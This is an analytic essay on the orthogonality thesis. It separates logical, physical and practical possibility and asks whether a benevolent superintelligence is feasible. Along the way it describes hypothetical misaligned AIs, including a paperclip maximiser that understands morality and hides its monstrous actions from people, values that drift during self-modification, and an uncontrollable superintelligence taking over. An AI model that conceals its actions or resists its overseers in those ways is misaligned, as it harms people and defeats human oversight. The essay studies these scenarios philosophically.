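# Logical, physical and practical possibility in the orthogonality thesis

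## The thesis and three meanings of "possible"

The orthogonality thesis, a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it and gave it this standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). "Orthogonal" means at right angles. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, so that each point pairs a level of intelligence with a goal. He claims that nearly every point stands for an agent that could exist.

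This gives writers on AI safety hope that someone could build an AI that is good to people. It also leads them to warn that someone could try, get it wrong, and end up with a highly intelligent AI that never decides to be good of its own accord. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, gives these two propositions as the reason for discussing the thesis.

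Both of them rely on the word "could", which is ambiguous. A mind might be logically possible, meaning that its description contains no contradiction, physically possible, meaning that the laws of nature allow it, or practically possible, meaning that someone could actually build it. Anyone who hopes for a benevolent superintelligence has reason to care which kind of possibility the thesis asserts.

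### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, with no judgement on the ends. He illustrates this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a pinprick next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be superb at scheduling his pain for Tuesdays, and "intelligence" here covers only that kind of skill. He treats moral truth in the same way. Even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, an agent might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to understand them.

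The thesis as worded depends on this thin definition. If "intelligent" meant "wise about what to want", an intelligent agent with a worthless goal would be a contradiction in terms, and the thesis would be false by definition. The reply on Arbital is that the choice of word makes no practical difference, because an agent able to build Dyson spheres (shells of solar collectors around a star) has the same power over the world whether or not philosophers call it intelligent.

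Bostrom's later book never defines "final goal", according to *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on it. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, defines it as a goal that an agent strives towards for its own sake, whereas an agent pursues an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. Bostrom imagines one AI whose sole fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and another whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips in existence. The sand-counter might learn to sail, raise money and design better sieves, but these would all be instrumental goals, and the AI would drop any that stopped helping it count.

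How would anyone tell from outside that a system has a goal? Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, a defence of the thesis that the journal *Analysis and Metaphysics* published in 2013, offers an informal test: an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, ice cream is among its goals. (The test does not reveal whether the agent wants the ice cream for itself or for the money, so it picks out goals in general and leaves the final ones still to find.)

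A superintelligence is a system that outperforms the best humans at all or almost all cognitive tasks. Armstrong writes that what he calls a superhuman AI would do the best research, write the most successful novels and run companies better than anyone else. A superintelligent sand-counter could therefore outdo every human physicist and diplomat, and it would use its skill in physics and diplomacy to help it count sand.

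### Logical, physical and practical possibility

Philosophers outside AI have long noticed that "cannot" has many meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with a list of ten examples. Nobody can be both married and a bachelor, because of what the words mean. Nothing can travel faster than light, because of a law of nature. Nobody can get from London to New York in under an hour, because no one has yet built a plane that fast.

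These three examples correspond to the three strengths of possibility that matter for the thesis. Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. It is physically possible if it could exist under the actual laws of nature and within the resources of the universe. It is practically possible if people could build it with the knowledge, time and resources they can expect to have.

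The reference to the universe's resources makes physical possibility a little stricter here than in most philosophy, where consistency with physical laws is enough. The difference matters for minds because a computer with more parts than the universe has atoms might break no physical law, but there would not be enough matter to build it.

Many philosophers also recognise metaphysical possibility, which depends on the natures of things. On this view, gold with atomic number 78 is impossible, although the description contains no contradiction and it took empirical work to discover the impossibility. Gyenis (2025), in *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility*, reports that the philosopher John Norton accepts only logical and empirical possibility, and holds that the other kinds either reduce to those two or cannot be defended. Even if much of this is right, the threefold division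 is still useful because each kind of possibility needs a different check. Logical possibility requires checking the description for contradictions, physical possibility requires checking it against physics, and practical possibility requires checking what builders can do.

The three strengths sit one inside another. To be physically possible a thing must have a consistent description and must also fit the laws and the available matter and energy. To be practically possible it must satisfy all of that and must also lie within reach of some actual builders. Each step adds conditions, and added conditions can only shrink the set of things that pass:

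practically possible ⊆ physically possible ⊆ logically possible

So anything people could build is physically possible, and anything physically possible is logically possible. Neither inference works in reverse. A spaceship that travels faster than light can be described without contradiction, but the laws of physics rule it out. A Dyson sphere seems to break no physical law, but nobody alive can build one.

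For impossibility, the implications run in the opposite direction. If a thing's description contradicts itself, the thing is logically, physically and practically impossible. If a law of nature forbids it, it is physically and practically impossible but can still be logically possible. A failed project shows only that those builders did not manage it with the money they had, whereas one working example shows that things of exactly that kind are possible in all three senses.

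Practical possibility also differs from the other two because it depends on the builder, the date and the budget. Nobody could land a crew on the Moon in 1950. By 1969 NASA could, at a price few other governments could have paid, although logic and the laws of nature had not changed. A claim that something is practically possible is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the builder, the date and the budget.

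### From a flight to a paperclip maximiser

Travelling from London to New York in under an hour is logically possible because the description contains no contradiction, unlike that of a non-stop flight that lands in Iceland on the way. The trip is also physically possible, since the cities are about 5,600 kilometres apart and a spacecraft in low orbit covers that distance in about twelve minutes. Whether it is practically possible depends on the resources and time available. A traveller with a credit card cannot make the trip this week, but a government with a rocket programme, two decades and a very large budget might be able to. The traveller and a rocket engineer could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the trip is "possible", because they are using the word in different senses.

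A paperclip maximiser is a superintelligence whose only final goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. Its description combines a skill (finding plans that work) with a rule for ranking outcomes (more paperclips are better). In the thin sense of intelligence, this combination has no obvious contradiction, but it is a further question whether being easy to conceive shows that such a mind is possible.

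Physical possibility requires more than logical possibility. Some arrangement of matter, no larger than the universe can supply, would have to be able to plan at a superhuman level and rank its plans by how many paperclips they would produce. A paperclip maximiser could be logically possible and still not meet this requirement. For example, if minds with this goal needed vastly more computation than minds with other goals to reach the same competence, the universe might not have enough matter to build one.

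A paperclip maximiser is practically possible only if a team can both build a superintelligence and make paperclips its final goal. A team might learn to build a superintelligence but find that its methods reliably produce one with a different final goal. For that team, a superintelligence would be practically possible but a paperclip maximiser would not.

The same three questions apply if the goal is human welfare instead of paperclips, but changing the goal may change some answers and not others. Logical possibility seems to depend very little on the goal, while practical possibility could depend on it a great deal, since some goals may be much harder than others to describe, teach or check.

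### What Bostrom's wording claims

Bostrom qualifies nearly every part of his formulation. He says that "possible agents" can vary freely in intelligence and goals, and that the two "could in principle" be combined. He uses "more or less" twice, once for the levels of intelligence and once for the goals. He is more specific when he explains his graph, calling each point a "logically possible artificial agent", subject to some weak constraints.

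Bostrom states most plainly how strong the thesis is in footnote 4 of the paper. He writes that it implies that "most any combination of final goal and intelligence level is logically possible", but not that it would be "practically easy" to give a superintelligence some arbitrary or human-respecting goal, even for people who already knew how to build the intelligence.

Footnote 4 claims only that a benevolent superintelligence is logically possible, meaning that the idea involves no contradiction. This is the weakest of the three meanings of "possible". The footnote adds that it isn't claiming such a system would be easy to make, but this leaves open whether anyone could make one at all. It doesn't mention physical possibility, and it doesn't address practical possibility either, because something can be practically possible and still very hard, as the Moon landing was.

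Later readers have filled the gap in different ways. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes Bostrom and Armstrong to claim that logic and physics allow all but a few combinations of intelligence and motivation, which goes further than the footnote. Armstrong distinguishes whether an agent can exist in theory from whether people could build it. On the theoretical question, he moves from agents with impossible resources to agents that could exist in our world, so his argument covers all three meanings of "possible" in turn. He concedes that his results do not prove the thesis for agents that people could build, though he thinks they make it more likely.

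The meaning of "possible" can affect how confident a person should be in the thesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and early proponent of the thesis, gave it 99 per cent confidence. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected to this figure in the comments on the Arbital entry. He argued that if "can exist" means physical possibility, resources are limited, so the claim has to be about minds that use them efficiently, and 99 per cent is "clearly crazy". Yudkowsky replied that he had not given the figure lightly and suspected that they were talking about different things.

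On any reading of "could", the thesis asserts that a suitable agent exists among the possible designs, not that every design can take every goal. Arbital gives the example of AIXI-tl, a theoretical design that can care only about direct functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. Nobody could easily rework it to want large diamonds to exist in the world. AIXI-tl is not a counterexample to the thesis, because some other design might want diamonds. But a builder needs the design they are using to accept the goal they choose, so the Arbital entry states the builder's version as a separate claim. This claim, "value loadability", is that at least one humanly feasible method of developing advanced agents leaves the choice of goal free. It is a claim about practical possibility, and it can be false even if the orthogonality thesis is true.

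The same looseness applies to the agent's environment. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong thesis, on which nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is compatible in any environment, from a weak one, on which nearly every pairing is compatible in some environment. The paper claims counterexamples only to the strong thesis. Footnote 4 requires only the weak one. But for a superintelligence to stay benevolent on Earth, among humans and rival machines, superintelligence and benevolence must be compatible in that particular environment.

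Elsewhere in the same paper Bostrom makes practical claims, which compare how difficult it would be to build different AIs. After introducing the sand-counter and the paperclip maximiser, he says it would be easier to create an AI with simple goals like these than one with human-like values and dispositions. In his conclusion he writes that a superintelligence devoted to the decimals of pi is "no less possible", and "probably technically easier", to build than one that values human welfare. Nothing in footnote 4 supports these claims. A description either contains a contradiction or does not, so logic alone cannot make one goal easier to install than another.

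These practical claims could also be wrong even if the thesis is right. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* suggests that wholly alien minds may be possible in principle but so hard to design from scratch that the practical routes to AI are copying brains or simulating evolution, which would produce motives like ours. Human-like goals would then be easier to give an AI than the goal of calculating pi. The essay also points out that Bostrom's remark about simple goals asserts a fairly strong relationship between intelligence and goals, even though the word "orthogonality" suggests that the two are independent.

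The name probably causes some confusion. In statistics people often take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", which is a claim about what usually happens. Showing that something is possible, in any sense, doesn't settle what usually happens. The essay reports two polls on what the thesis implies. In one, 14 of 16 respondents chose the option that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options describing theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, and the essay notes that respondents may have understood "no relationship" as "no strict logical implication". Still, a fair number of people who accept the thesis seem to have accepted something Bostrom did not argue for.

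Critics also switch between the meanings. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in *The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True*, rejects what he calls the practical version, arguing that anyone who accepts it cannot see education and knowledge as ways to improve people morally. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) presents the thesis as a claim about what an agent could pursue "in theory" and then dismisses paperclip scenarios as highly unrealistic, because evolved intelligence is full of values from the start. Both objections may be sound, but neither refutes footnote 4, because education can improve most people even if a brilliant villain is possible, and a scenario can be unrealistic without being contradictory.

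### Goals that the thesis leaves out

Bostrom's "more or less" covers some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may be unable to have very complex motivations, because they would take more memory than it has. To count as having a goal, an agent may also need that goal to be properly connected to its decision-making, and the connection takes processing power. An intelligent mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long.

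Armstrong says more bluntly that the thesis, taken literally, is false. He sets aside two classes of goal. One class refers to the agent's own intelligence, either directly ("I want to be much less efficient!") or indirectly, as when an agent wants to impress people who want it to be less efficient. An agent of any intelligence might start out with such a goal, but it would not stay at that level of intelligence, and Armstrong finds it hard to see how it could have become intelligent in the first place.

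His most exotic case in this class is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the being it would be if it were more intelligent. A Gödel statement for a system of reasoning is, roughly, a true statement that the system cannot prove. If the agent becomes that more intelligent being, it will be unable to prove the statement.

The other class consists of goals too complex to hold. If a goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or if the agent needs twenty years each time it checks its goal, the agent cannot function as an intelligent being on any reasonable scale. Unlike those in the Gödel case, these goals involve no contradiction. Armstrong excludes them because matter and time are limited, which already moves him from logical possibility towards physical possibility.

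Armstrong's restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is of feasible complexity and does not refer intrinsically to the agent's own intelligence. He leaves out lower levels of intelligence because one can always make an agent less intelligent. This reasoning is slightly incomplete because, as Bostrom points out, a simple mind may not have room for a complex goal, but that doesn't affect the thesis for superintelligence.

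The thesis can still cover a goal that nobody could achieve. Armstrong thinks an agent can have the goal of disproving a basic rule of classical logic; it would look for an inconsistency, as mathematicians have occasionally done. The Arbital entry is stricter and limits its claim about competent agents to goals that are themselves tractable, which excludes making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. The two positions are compatible because Armstrong's is about having a goal and the entry's is about being good at pursuing it.

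Benevolence does not obviously fall under any of these exclusions. It need not refer to the agent's own intelligence, and although the good of others is a complicated goal, some people hold at least a rough version of it in an ordinary human brain.

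## What a feasible benevolent superintelligence requires

If benevolence is not one of the exceptions, the orthogonality thesis seems to lead directly to the hopeful conclusion. Let D be the set of goals that the thesis covers. The argument is then:

1. For every goal in D, a superintelligence with that final goal is possible.
2. Benevolence is in D.
3. So a benevolent superintelligence is possible.

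This is valid, because it only applies a general claim to one of its cases. But "possible" occurs in both line 1 and line 3, and the argument works only if the word means the same thing each time. Write S(g) for "there is a superintelligence with final goal g", b for benevolence, and ◇ₖ for "it is possible in sense k that". The form is:

if ◇ₖ S(g) for every g in D, and b is in D, then ◇ₖ S(b)

Here k can stand for "logically", "physically" or "practically", as long as it means the same thing in every line. Footnote 4 of Bostrom's paper supplies only the logical version of line 1, so it can support only the logical version of line 3. Anyone who reads line 3 as a claim about engineering has to defend an engineering version of line 1 or find another argument.

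The Arbital entry calls orthogonality a "key premise" for the claims that people could build a nice AI and that they could try and fail. Both claims are about what people can do, so logical possibility can be at most one premise among several. The entry also says that the space of designs contains nice AIs to the extent that a person offered a billion dollars to be nice to someone could describe a physically achievable way to do it.

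One sceptic in the comments under the entry suspects that supporters of the thesis defend one form of it and then use another. The commenter calls the first form "true-but-useless" and the second "useful-but-implausible". "Useless" is a little harsh, since the first, logical form does answer anyone who thinks that a benevolent superintelligence is a contradiction in terms, but it gives very little guidance to anyone trying to build one.

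### How much of the thesis the conclusion needs

Bostrom's graph has a point for nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal, but the claim that a benevolent superintelligence is possible requires only one of them. Sand-counters and paperclip maximisers could all be impossible without affecting that claim. Even together, the two propositions on Arbital require only two points, for a nice superintelligence and one that is not.

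The thesis also doesn't guarantee that a superintelligence could be benevolent, because "more or less any goal" leaves room for exceptions, and benevolence could be one. If 99 goals out of 100 could go with superintelligence, the thesis would be true on most readings, even if the one exception were the goal people want. Paul Christiano raised this worry in his exchange with Yudkowsky under the Arbital entry. It seemed to him that if orthogonality failed, it was much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips. So line 2 of the argument needs its own defence, and evidence that an AI can have some simple, arbitrary goal is only indirect evidence that it can have a benevolent one.

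The orthogonality thesis is also not necessary for a benevolent superintelligence to be feasible. Suppose every sufficiently intelligent mind comes to care about the good of others. The thesis would then be false, because superintelligence would be compatible with only one kind of goal. But anyone who built a superintelligence would have built a benevolent one, so building a benevolent superintelligence would be easier than if the thesis were true.

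At least one other argument leads to the conclusion without the thesis. The same sceptical commenter found orthogonality unconvincing as an argument that a powerful mind could share humanity's values, and thought it better to argue that humanity itself could grow up to have arbitrarily high cognitive power. That argument starts from minds that already have the values, so the only remaining question is whether they could become more intelligent.

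If the orthogonality thesis is false, intelligence might drive every mind towards a goal unrelated to anyone's welfare, such as its own survival, and a benevolent superintelligence would then be impossible. A builder who knew only that the thesis was false would therefore know almost nothing useful until they learned which goals were still possible. Christiano thought most of the plausible ways the thesis could fail would be bad news. For example, he suggested that systems that simply want to reproduce and expand their influence might have a fundamental advantage over systems that want anything else.

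### Armstrong's argument about control

Armstrong (2012) argues in *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence* that if any superintelligence will inevitably converge on some true code of morality, then its creators can do nothing to prevent this. Anyone who claims such convergence must therefore also accept that the superintelligence will be uncontrollable.

In the comments on his post, which is only a few lines long, Armstrong explained that he meant to use it against philosophers who are moral realists (people who think there are moral facts whatever anyone believes) and doubt that AI will be very powerful. He said he knew quite a few people who believed in both convergence and control but had not considered the two beliefs together.

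The argument is hard to fault logically, because "inevitably" already implies "whatever the creators do", but for the same reason it doesn't show very much. A commenter, XiXiDu, compared it to the claim that if any superintelligent oracle must return the same answer to the same question, its creators cannot make it return a different one. Few people would be alarmed by that, since they wanted an oracle that gives the right answer. Another commenter, JGWeissman, said that people who believe in moral convergence usually accept Armstrong's conclusion and are pleased with it. They hope to build an AI smart enough to find the true morality and then do as it likes.

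Armstrong's title also doesn't match his text. The orthogonality thesis is false if enough pairings of intelligence and goal are impossible, whereas his premise is that only one goal is possible for a superintelligence. If ten very different goals were possible and no others, the thesis would be false, but builders could still choose among the ten. A commenter called shrink described another way the thesis could fail: almost all intelligences with the wrong moral system might crash or stop improving, without any of them changing its mind about morality. The builders' choice of goal would then matter a great deal, because a bad goal would give them a machine that never became a superintelligence, while a good one might let them succeed.

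The argument concerns only the system's final goal, so "uncontrollable" is too strong. The creators could still decide whether and when to build the system. As the commenter Eugine_Nier noted, they might also want to control it while its intelligence is growing, so that it does not destroy the Earth before learning that it should not.

Yudkowsky commented that a believer in convergence has to accept that, for every criterion except one, it is "mysteriously impossible" to build a system that generates actions, predicts their consequences and selects among them by that criterion. This seems very hard to believe as a claim about all possible systems. As Wei Dai replied, it is easier to believe about the systems that people have practical ways of building.

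A narrower conclusion still holds. People who rely on inevitability cannot also say that builders could make a superintelligence benevolent by choosing its goal well, because on their view nobody chooses the goal. Whether a benevolent superintelligence is feasible would then depend entirely on what the inevitable goal is and whether people can build a superintelligence. Armstrong did not claim much more. He wrote that he wouldn't pretend the argument was strong, but that he found it "kinda neat" and hadn't seen it in that form before.

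### Success if someone tries

Political philosophers have studied the difference between what could happen and what people could bring about, because they often accuse one another of proposing the infeasible. Lawford-Smith (2011) explains that conceptual or metaphysical possibility is too weak a test of feasibility, since almost every proposal under discussion would pass it, including the anarchist and communist ones. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith start from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about. They treat feasibility as a relation between particular agents, the actions and outcomes they pursue, and the historical context they act in.

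In *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, Brennan and Southwood (2007) reach their definition of feasibility by rejecting two simpler ones. The first is that an action is feasible if it is logically possible and permitted by the laws of nature. A person with no medical knowledge successfully carrying out a delicate brain operation would meet that definition, but nobody would call it feasible. The second is that an action is feasible if it is likely. In their counterexample, a father is so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed with the newspaper on Saturday instead of going to his daughter's hockey game, even though going is perfectly feasible.

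The two cases differ because, if each man tried, the father would get to the game and the amateur surgeon would probably kill the patient. Brennan and Southwood therefore define feasibility as a reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying.

A company that built a benevolent superintelligence by a fluke would prove that one was possible in all three senses, but it would be like the lucky amateur surgeon. A company that knew how to build one but sold something cheaper instead would be like the father.

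Lawford-Smith, in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, turns the idea into two formulas. An outcome O is feasible in a yes-or-no sense if there is some action A that gives it any chance at all:

P(O | A) > 0

Its degree of feasibility is the chance it has given the best action available to any agent:

P(O | best A)

She illustrates the difference with a vineyard whose grapes are about to spoil. If a lone picker is the only person nearby, one might still assign a tiny probability to the picker getting all the grapes in, so the outcome could pass the yes-or-no test. A fruit-pickers' union would very probably succeed, and only the second formula reflects how much better its chances are. A benevolent superintelligence would pass the yes-or-no test very easily, because if a program for one exists that would run on available computers, a person typing at random has some chance of producing it.

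Lawford-Smith also insists on asking "feasible for whom, and by when?" A crowd of people with no way of making decisions together does not count as an agent. An agent's own lack of motivation is no obstacle to feasibility, but other people's is, because it is part of the situation in which the agent acts. Humanity may be able to build a safe AI if every laboratory waits until it knows how, as is commonly thought. But building one may still not be feasible for any single laboratory, since the others may refuse to wait, and it isn't feasible for the laboratories as a group until they have a way to decide and act together.

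### A safe with a 12-digit code

Opening a safe without knowing its 12-digit code is physically possible but not feasible. Anyone who can press the keys can enter the right code in a few seconds. But there are 10¹² codes, and trying them all would take about 31,700 years even at one per second. Someone who did this for ten years without sleep would have about a 0.03 per cent chance of success.

The example is a problem for Lawford-Smith's second formula. The best action is to enter the right code, and the probability that the safe opens given that action is 1, so by the formula, the safe is perfectly easy to open. She considers the best action in order to be charitable. When judging whether someone can break a window, it is fair to consider what happens when they throw a brick rather than when they stare at it. With the safe, however, considering the best action treats the person as if they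 knew the code.

Brennan and Southwood's definition handles this better, because a person who tries to open the safe without knowing the code can only enter guesses. Lawford-Smith's account can be repaired using one of its own examples. She says that people who speak only one language are, for now, under a hard constraint against speaking another. They could make the sounds, but they lack the knowledge. Not knowing the code is the same sort of constraint. The person can choose to enter a guess but cannot yet choose to enter the right code.

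Small changes to the safe make an enormous difference:

| The safe | Prospects for someone who does not know the code |
|---|---|
| One code works, one try a second | About 31,700 years to try every code |
| One code works, a machine makes a million tries a second | Under 12 days to try every code |
| A million different codes work, one try a second | Under 12 days on average |
| The lock clicks at each correct digit, one try a second | Two minutes at most |
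| One wrong code destroys the contents | One chance in a trillion, at any speed |

People who agree that a benevolent superintelligence is possible can disagree about how hard it would be to build. An optimist may think that many designs would work, or that experiments on weaker AIs can show whether a design is on the right track. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic. He thinks that lessons from systems too weak to be dangerous may not carry over to dangerous ones, and that the first serious failure with a dangerous system would leave nobody alive to try again.

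The Arbital entry describes a space of minds a million bits wide, in which a claim of the form "some mind has this property" has 2^1,000,000 chances to be true. A space that large makes it more plausible that a good design exists. But someone searching for one also needs to know what fraction of the designs are good and whether anything points towards them, and they can infer neither from the size of the space.

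### What else has to be true

Showing that a benevolent superintelligence is feasible requires at least four premises beyond the logical thesis and the assumption that people can build a superintelligence.

Benevolence has to be coherent, which some proponents of impossibility arguments dispute, and builders have to be able to specify it. Christiano noted that an agent can have a complex goal indirectly, as in "I want whatever is written in the envelope over there", so builders might be able to point at what is good for people without writing it out in full. The pointer would still have to pick out the right thing, since an AI that wants whatever people say they want could do them a lot of harm.

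Builders also have to be able to find a design that has this goal. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave this as its main concern in *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013). It was more worried that no one knew how to create a self-modifying AI with known, stable preferences than that bad people would build AI first.

A speaker in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) wanted to know how much more work a team that could already build a general AI would need to do to build a friendly one. The speaker expected some designs close to a friendly one to be worse than a paperclip maximiser. An AI that cared about keeping people alive but not about whether they suffered might be an example. If so, a nearly correct design could be more dangerous than a wildly wrong one.

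The goal then has to last. Lawford-Smith makes this part of feasibility, since an action is a means to an outcome only if the outcome is more or less stable. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky expects that, by default, researchers with shallow insight will build an AI that improves itself haphazardly, and that some of the improvements will shift its values. He expects the AI to eventually become smart enough to modify itself without such accidents, after which its values will no longer change, whatever they have become.

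Small risks add up over many changes. If each change had a 1 in 1,000 chance of spoiling the goal, the goal would survive 1,000 changes only about 37 per cent of the time. Benevolence may also be unusually fragile. According to Arbital, Christiano thinks there is a significant probability that only some goals can stay stable in a powerful AI that reflects on itself, and that human-friendly goals may not be among them. One possible reason is that people can adequately supervise only goals that are direct functions of what the AI senses.

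Finally, all this has to work in the time available, and nobody knows how much time that is. In a comment at Econlib (2016), Yudkowsky calls timelines the hardest part of the subject to forecast. As an example, he says that the physicist Enrico Fermi thought net energy from nuclear power was fifty years away, and two years later oversaw the building of the first uranium pile to go critical. A team could similarly underestimate its own progress or its rivals'.

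A benevolent AI that arrives after a rival may be too late. In Christiano's toy model, two projects compete and the more productive one takes over the world. Productivity varies at random, typically by a factor of two. A project with a 5 per cent handicap wins about 48 per cent of the time, so a small loss of efficiency hardly matters. On the same assumptions, a project with a tenth of its rival's expected productivity would win about 1 per cent of the time. He thought people were prone to misjudge which situation they were in, and to argue that a method is 10 per cent as effective as another when it is really 0.0001 per cent as effective.

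All four of these premises have to be true. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 41 per cent. Someone could therefore be fairly optimistic about each one and still expect the project to fail.

### The textbook from the future

In 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, but began by saying that he wasn't claiming anything was impossible in principle. He thought that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that work robustly in practice, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He didn't think they were on course to succeed without the textbook on the first try that mattered.

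The textbook is to AI what a slip of paper with the code is to the safe. Yudkowsky uses an example from machine learning to show that even a very simple solution can take a long time to find. For decades, most neural networks passed their signals through sigmoids, S-shaped functions that work badly when a network has many layers. Researchers eventually replaced them with the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The ReLU takes one line of code, but it took decades for anyone to discover it, check that it worked and make it popular.

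Yudkowsky thus grants more than logical possibility. He says that human science could solve the problem given a century and unlimited retries, so he thinks a solution is practically possible for builders in a much better position than the actual ones. He denies that it is feasible for the actual builders. His standard for "aligned" is also far lower than benevolence, so if an aligned AI is infeasible, a benevolent one is too. He says he would accept an AI that performs some enormous task with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

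His optimism about the textbook is a guess, because nobody knows what it would contain. His confidence that the solutions are simple is not evidence that they exist.

He seems to have held this position steadily. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Adler's review notes that the two do not believe alignment is impossible. It is so hard because there may be only one chance to get it right. Astral Codex Ten describes their remedy as an immediate ban on AI capabilities research, which would restart only in some distant future when the situation looks more promising. They would have no reason to plan for a restart if they thought a good superintelligence was impossible.

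The ban also fits Brennan and Southwood's view that people ought to do something only if it is feasible, and that when the best option is infeasible, a lesser one may become what they ought to do. For example, someone who has missed the last plane to a friend's wedding should call and apologise.

Yudkowsky does not always distinguish infeasibility from unwillingness. Lawfare, which finds his pessimism unchanged since 2022, quotes him as saying that year that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard", and that survival is "unattainable". If people will fail because they won't try, they are like the father in bed, and survival is attainable. It is unattainable only if they would fail even if they tried, or if no group able to try could be formed in time.

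### Three conclusions and the strength each needs

A team that wanted to build a good superintelligence might build a harmful one by mistake. The risk of a bad outcome therefore depends on how likely a harmful system is given what people will actually do, not on how likely they would be to succeed if they tried to build one. Yudkowsky agrees that possibility is not enough, writing in a comment at Econlib that "possibility" doesn't mean anything and "only probabilities matter". TheAncientGeek, a commenter under Armstrong's post, used the same point to criticize the thesis, arguing that each stage of the argument for danger needs a non-negligible probability and that a version of orthogonality that asserts only possibility cannot establish that probability.

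| Conclusion | Strength it needs | What the logical thesis contributes | What it leaves to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good one is feasible | Practical possibility, with a reasonable chance of success for a particular builder who tries within a stated time | No contradiction in the idea, provided that benevolence is in D | That people can build a superintelligence, specify benevolence, find a design that has it, make it last, and do so in time |
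| A good one is not guaranteed | Practical possibility of a superintelligence that is not benevolent, even if only by accident | Intelligence does not include benevolence by definition | That some method builders might use can produce such a system |
| A bad one is a live risk | A non-negligible probability that someone builds one, whether or not anyone means to | No contradiction in the idea | Which goals the methods in use tend to produce, and how often builders would notice a bad one in time |

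## Thought experiments: what imagining such a mind shows

People often describe a mind that has both intelligence and a strange goal to argue that the two can go together. Bostrom writes that one can "easily conceive" of an AI whose only goal is to count sand, and most readers probably can. But people can also conceive of perpetual motion machines, which are physically impossible, so the argument depends on what conceiving of something shows about whether it is possible.

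### Four ways to imagine a mind with a strange goal

Bostrom starts by noting that people have met few kinds of mind. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains had the same structure and types of neuron, so their minds are close together in the space of all possible minds. Someone who feels sure that any clever mind would get bored of paperclips is generalising from human minds, which are a tiny cluster in that space.

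The size of the space of possible minds is a good reason to distrust intuitions about what every mind must want, but a much weaker reason to believe that any particular mind is possible. Even a very large space can't contain something whose description contradicts itself. Arbital's million-bit space of minds is enormous, but a space of computer programs of the same size contains none that prints the largest prime number, because there is no largest prime.

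The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Two people who both believe it is raining may do opposite things, because one wants to stay dry and the other wants to jump in puddles. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could learn every fact without acquiring a new final goal.

The Arbital entry uses another of Hume's ideas, that statements about what is the case differ in kind from statements about what ought to be. "How many paperclips would this plan produce?" and "Which plan would produce the most?" are both questions of fact. An agent that carries out the answer to the second question never has to ask what it ought to do. If it took a person apart for their atoms, it would do so without having considered the value of human life, so it wouldn't be disagreeing with them about it. Its behaviour would therefore be no evidence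 that morality is arbitrary, and people who believe in objective morality can accept the argument.

Parfit gives a more detailed case, a hedonist who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Parfit stipulates that no false beliefs explain the man's preference. The man knows that the operation he chooses to have on Tuesday will hurt more than the alternative, that he will be the one in pain, and that "Tuesday" is only a label on a calendar.

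He cares about present pain in the normal way, so when Tuesday comes he will want to cancel the operation. If he is a good planner, he will foresee this on Monday and ask a friend to lock him in the hospital. His preference makes his life worse, but it doesn't seem to stop him from planning well.

The last case is a paperclip maximiser that understands morality perfectly and is unmoved by it. It could write excellent papers on ethics and predict which of its actions people would find monstrous, and it would use this knowledge to hide those actions. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Dung allows that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at working out what it ought to do, but it might still have no interest in doing it.

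### When imagining something is evidence that it is possible

Philosophers disagree about how conceiving of something bears on whether it is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* (2007) contrasts two kinds of account. Stephen Yablo holds that conceiving of a thing is evidence that it is possible. David Chalmers holds that conceiving of it in the right way guarantees that it is possible, but he sets very strict conditions for what counts as the right way.

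Chalmers distinguishes negative from positive conceiving. People conceive of a claim negatively when they cannot rule it out, which is weak evidence that it is possible. For example, nobody has found a contradiction in Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) or in its denial. But one of the two must be impossible, because mathematical truths could not have been otherwise. People conceive of a claim positively when they construct a scenario detailed enough to make the claim true in it.

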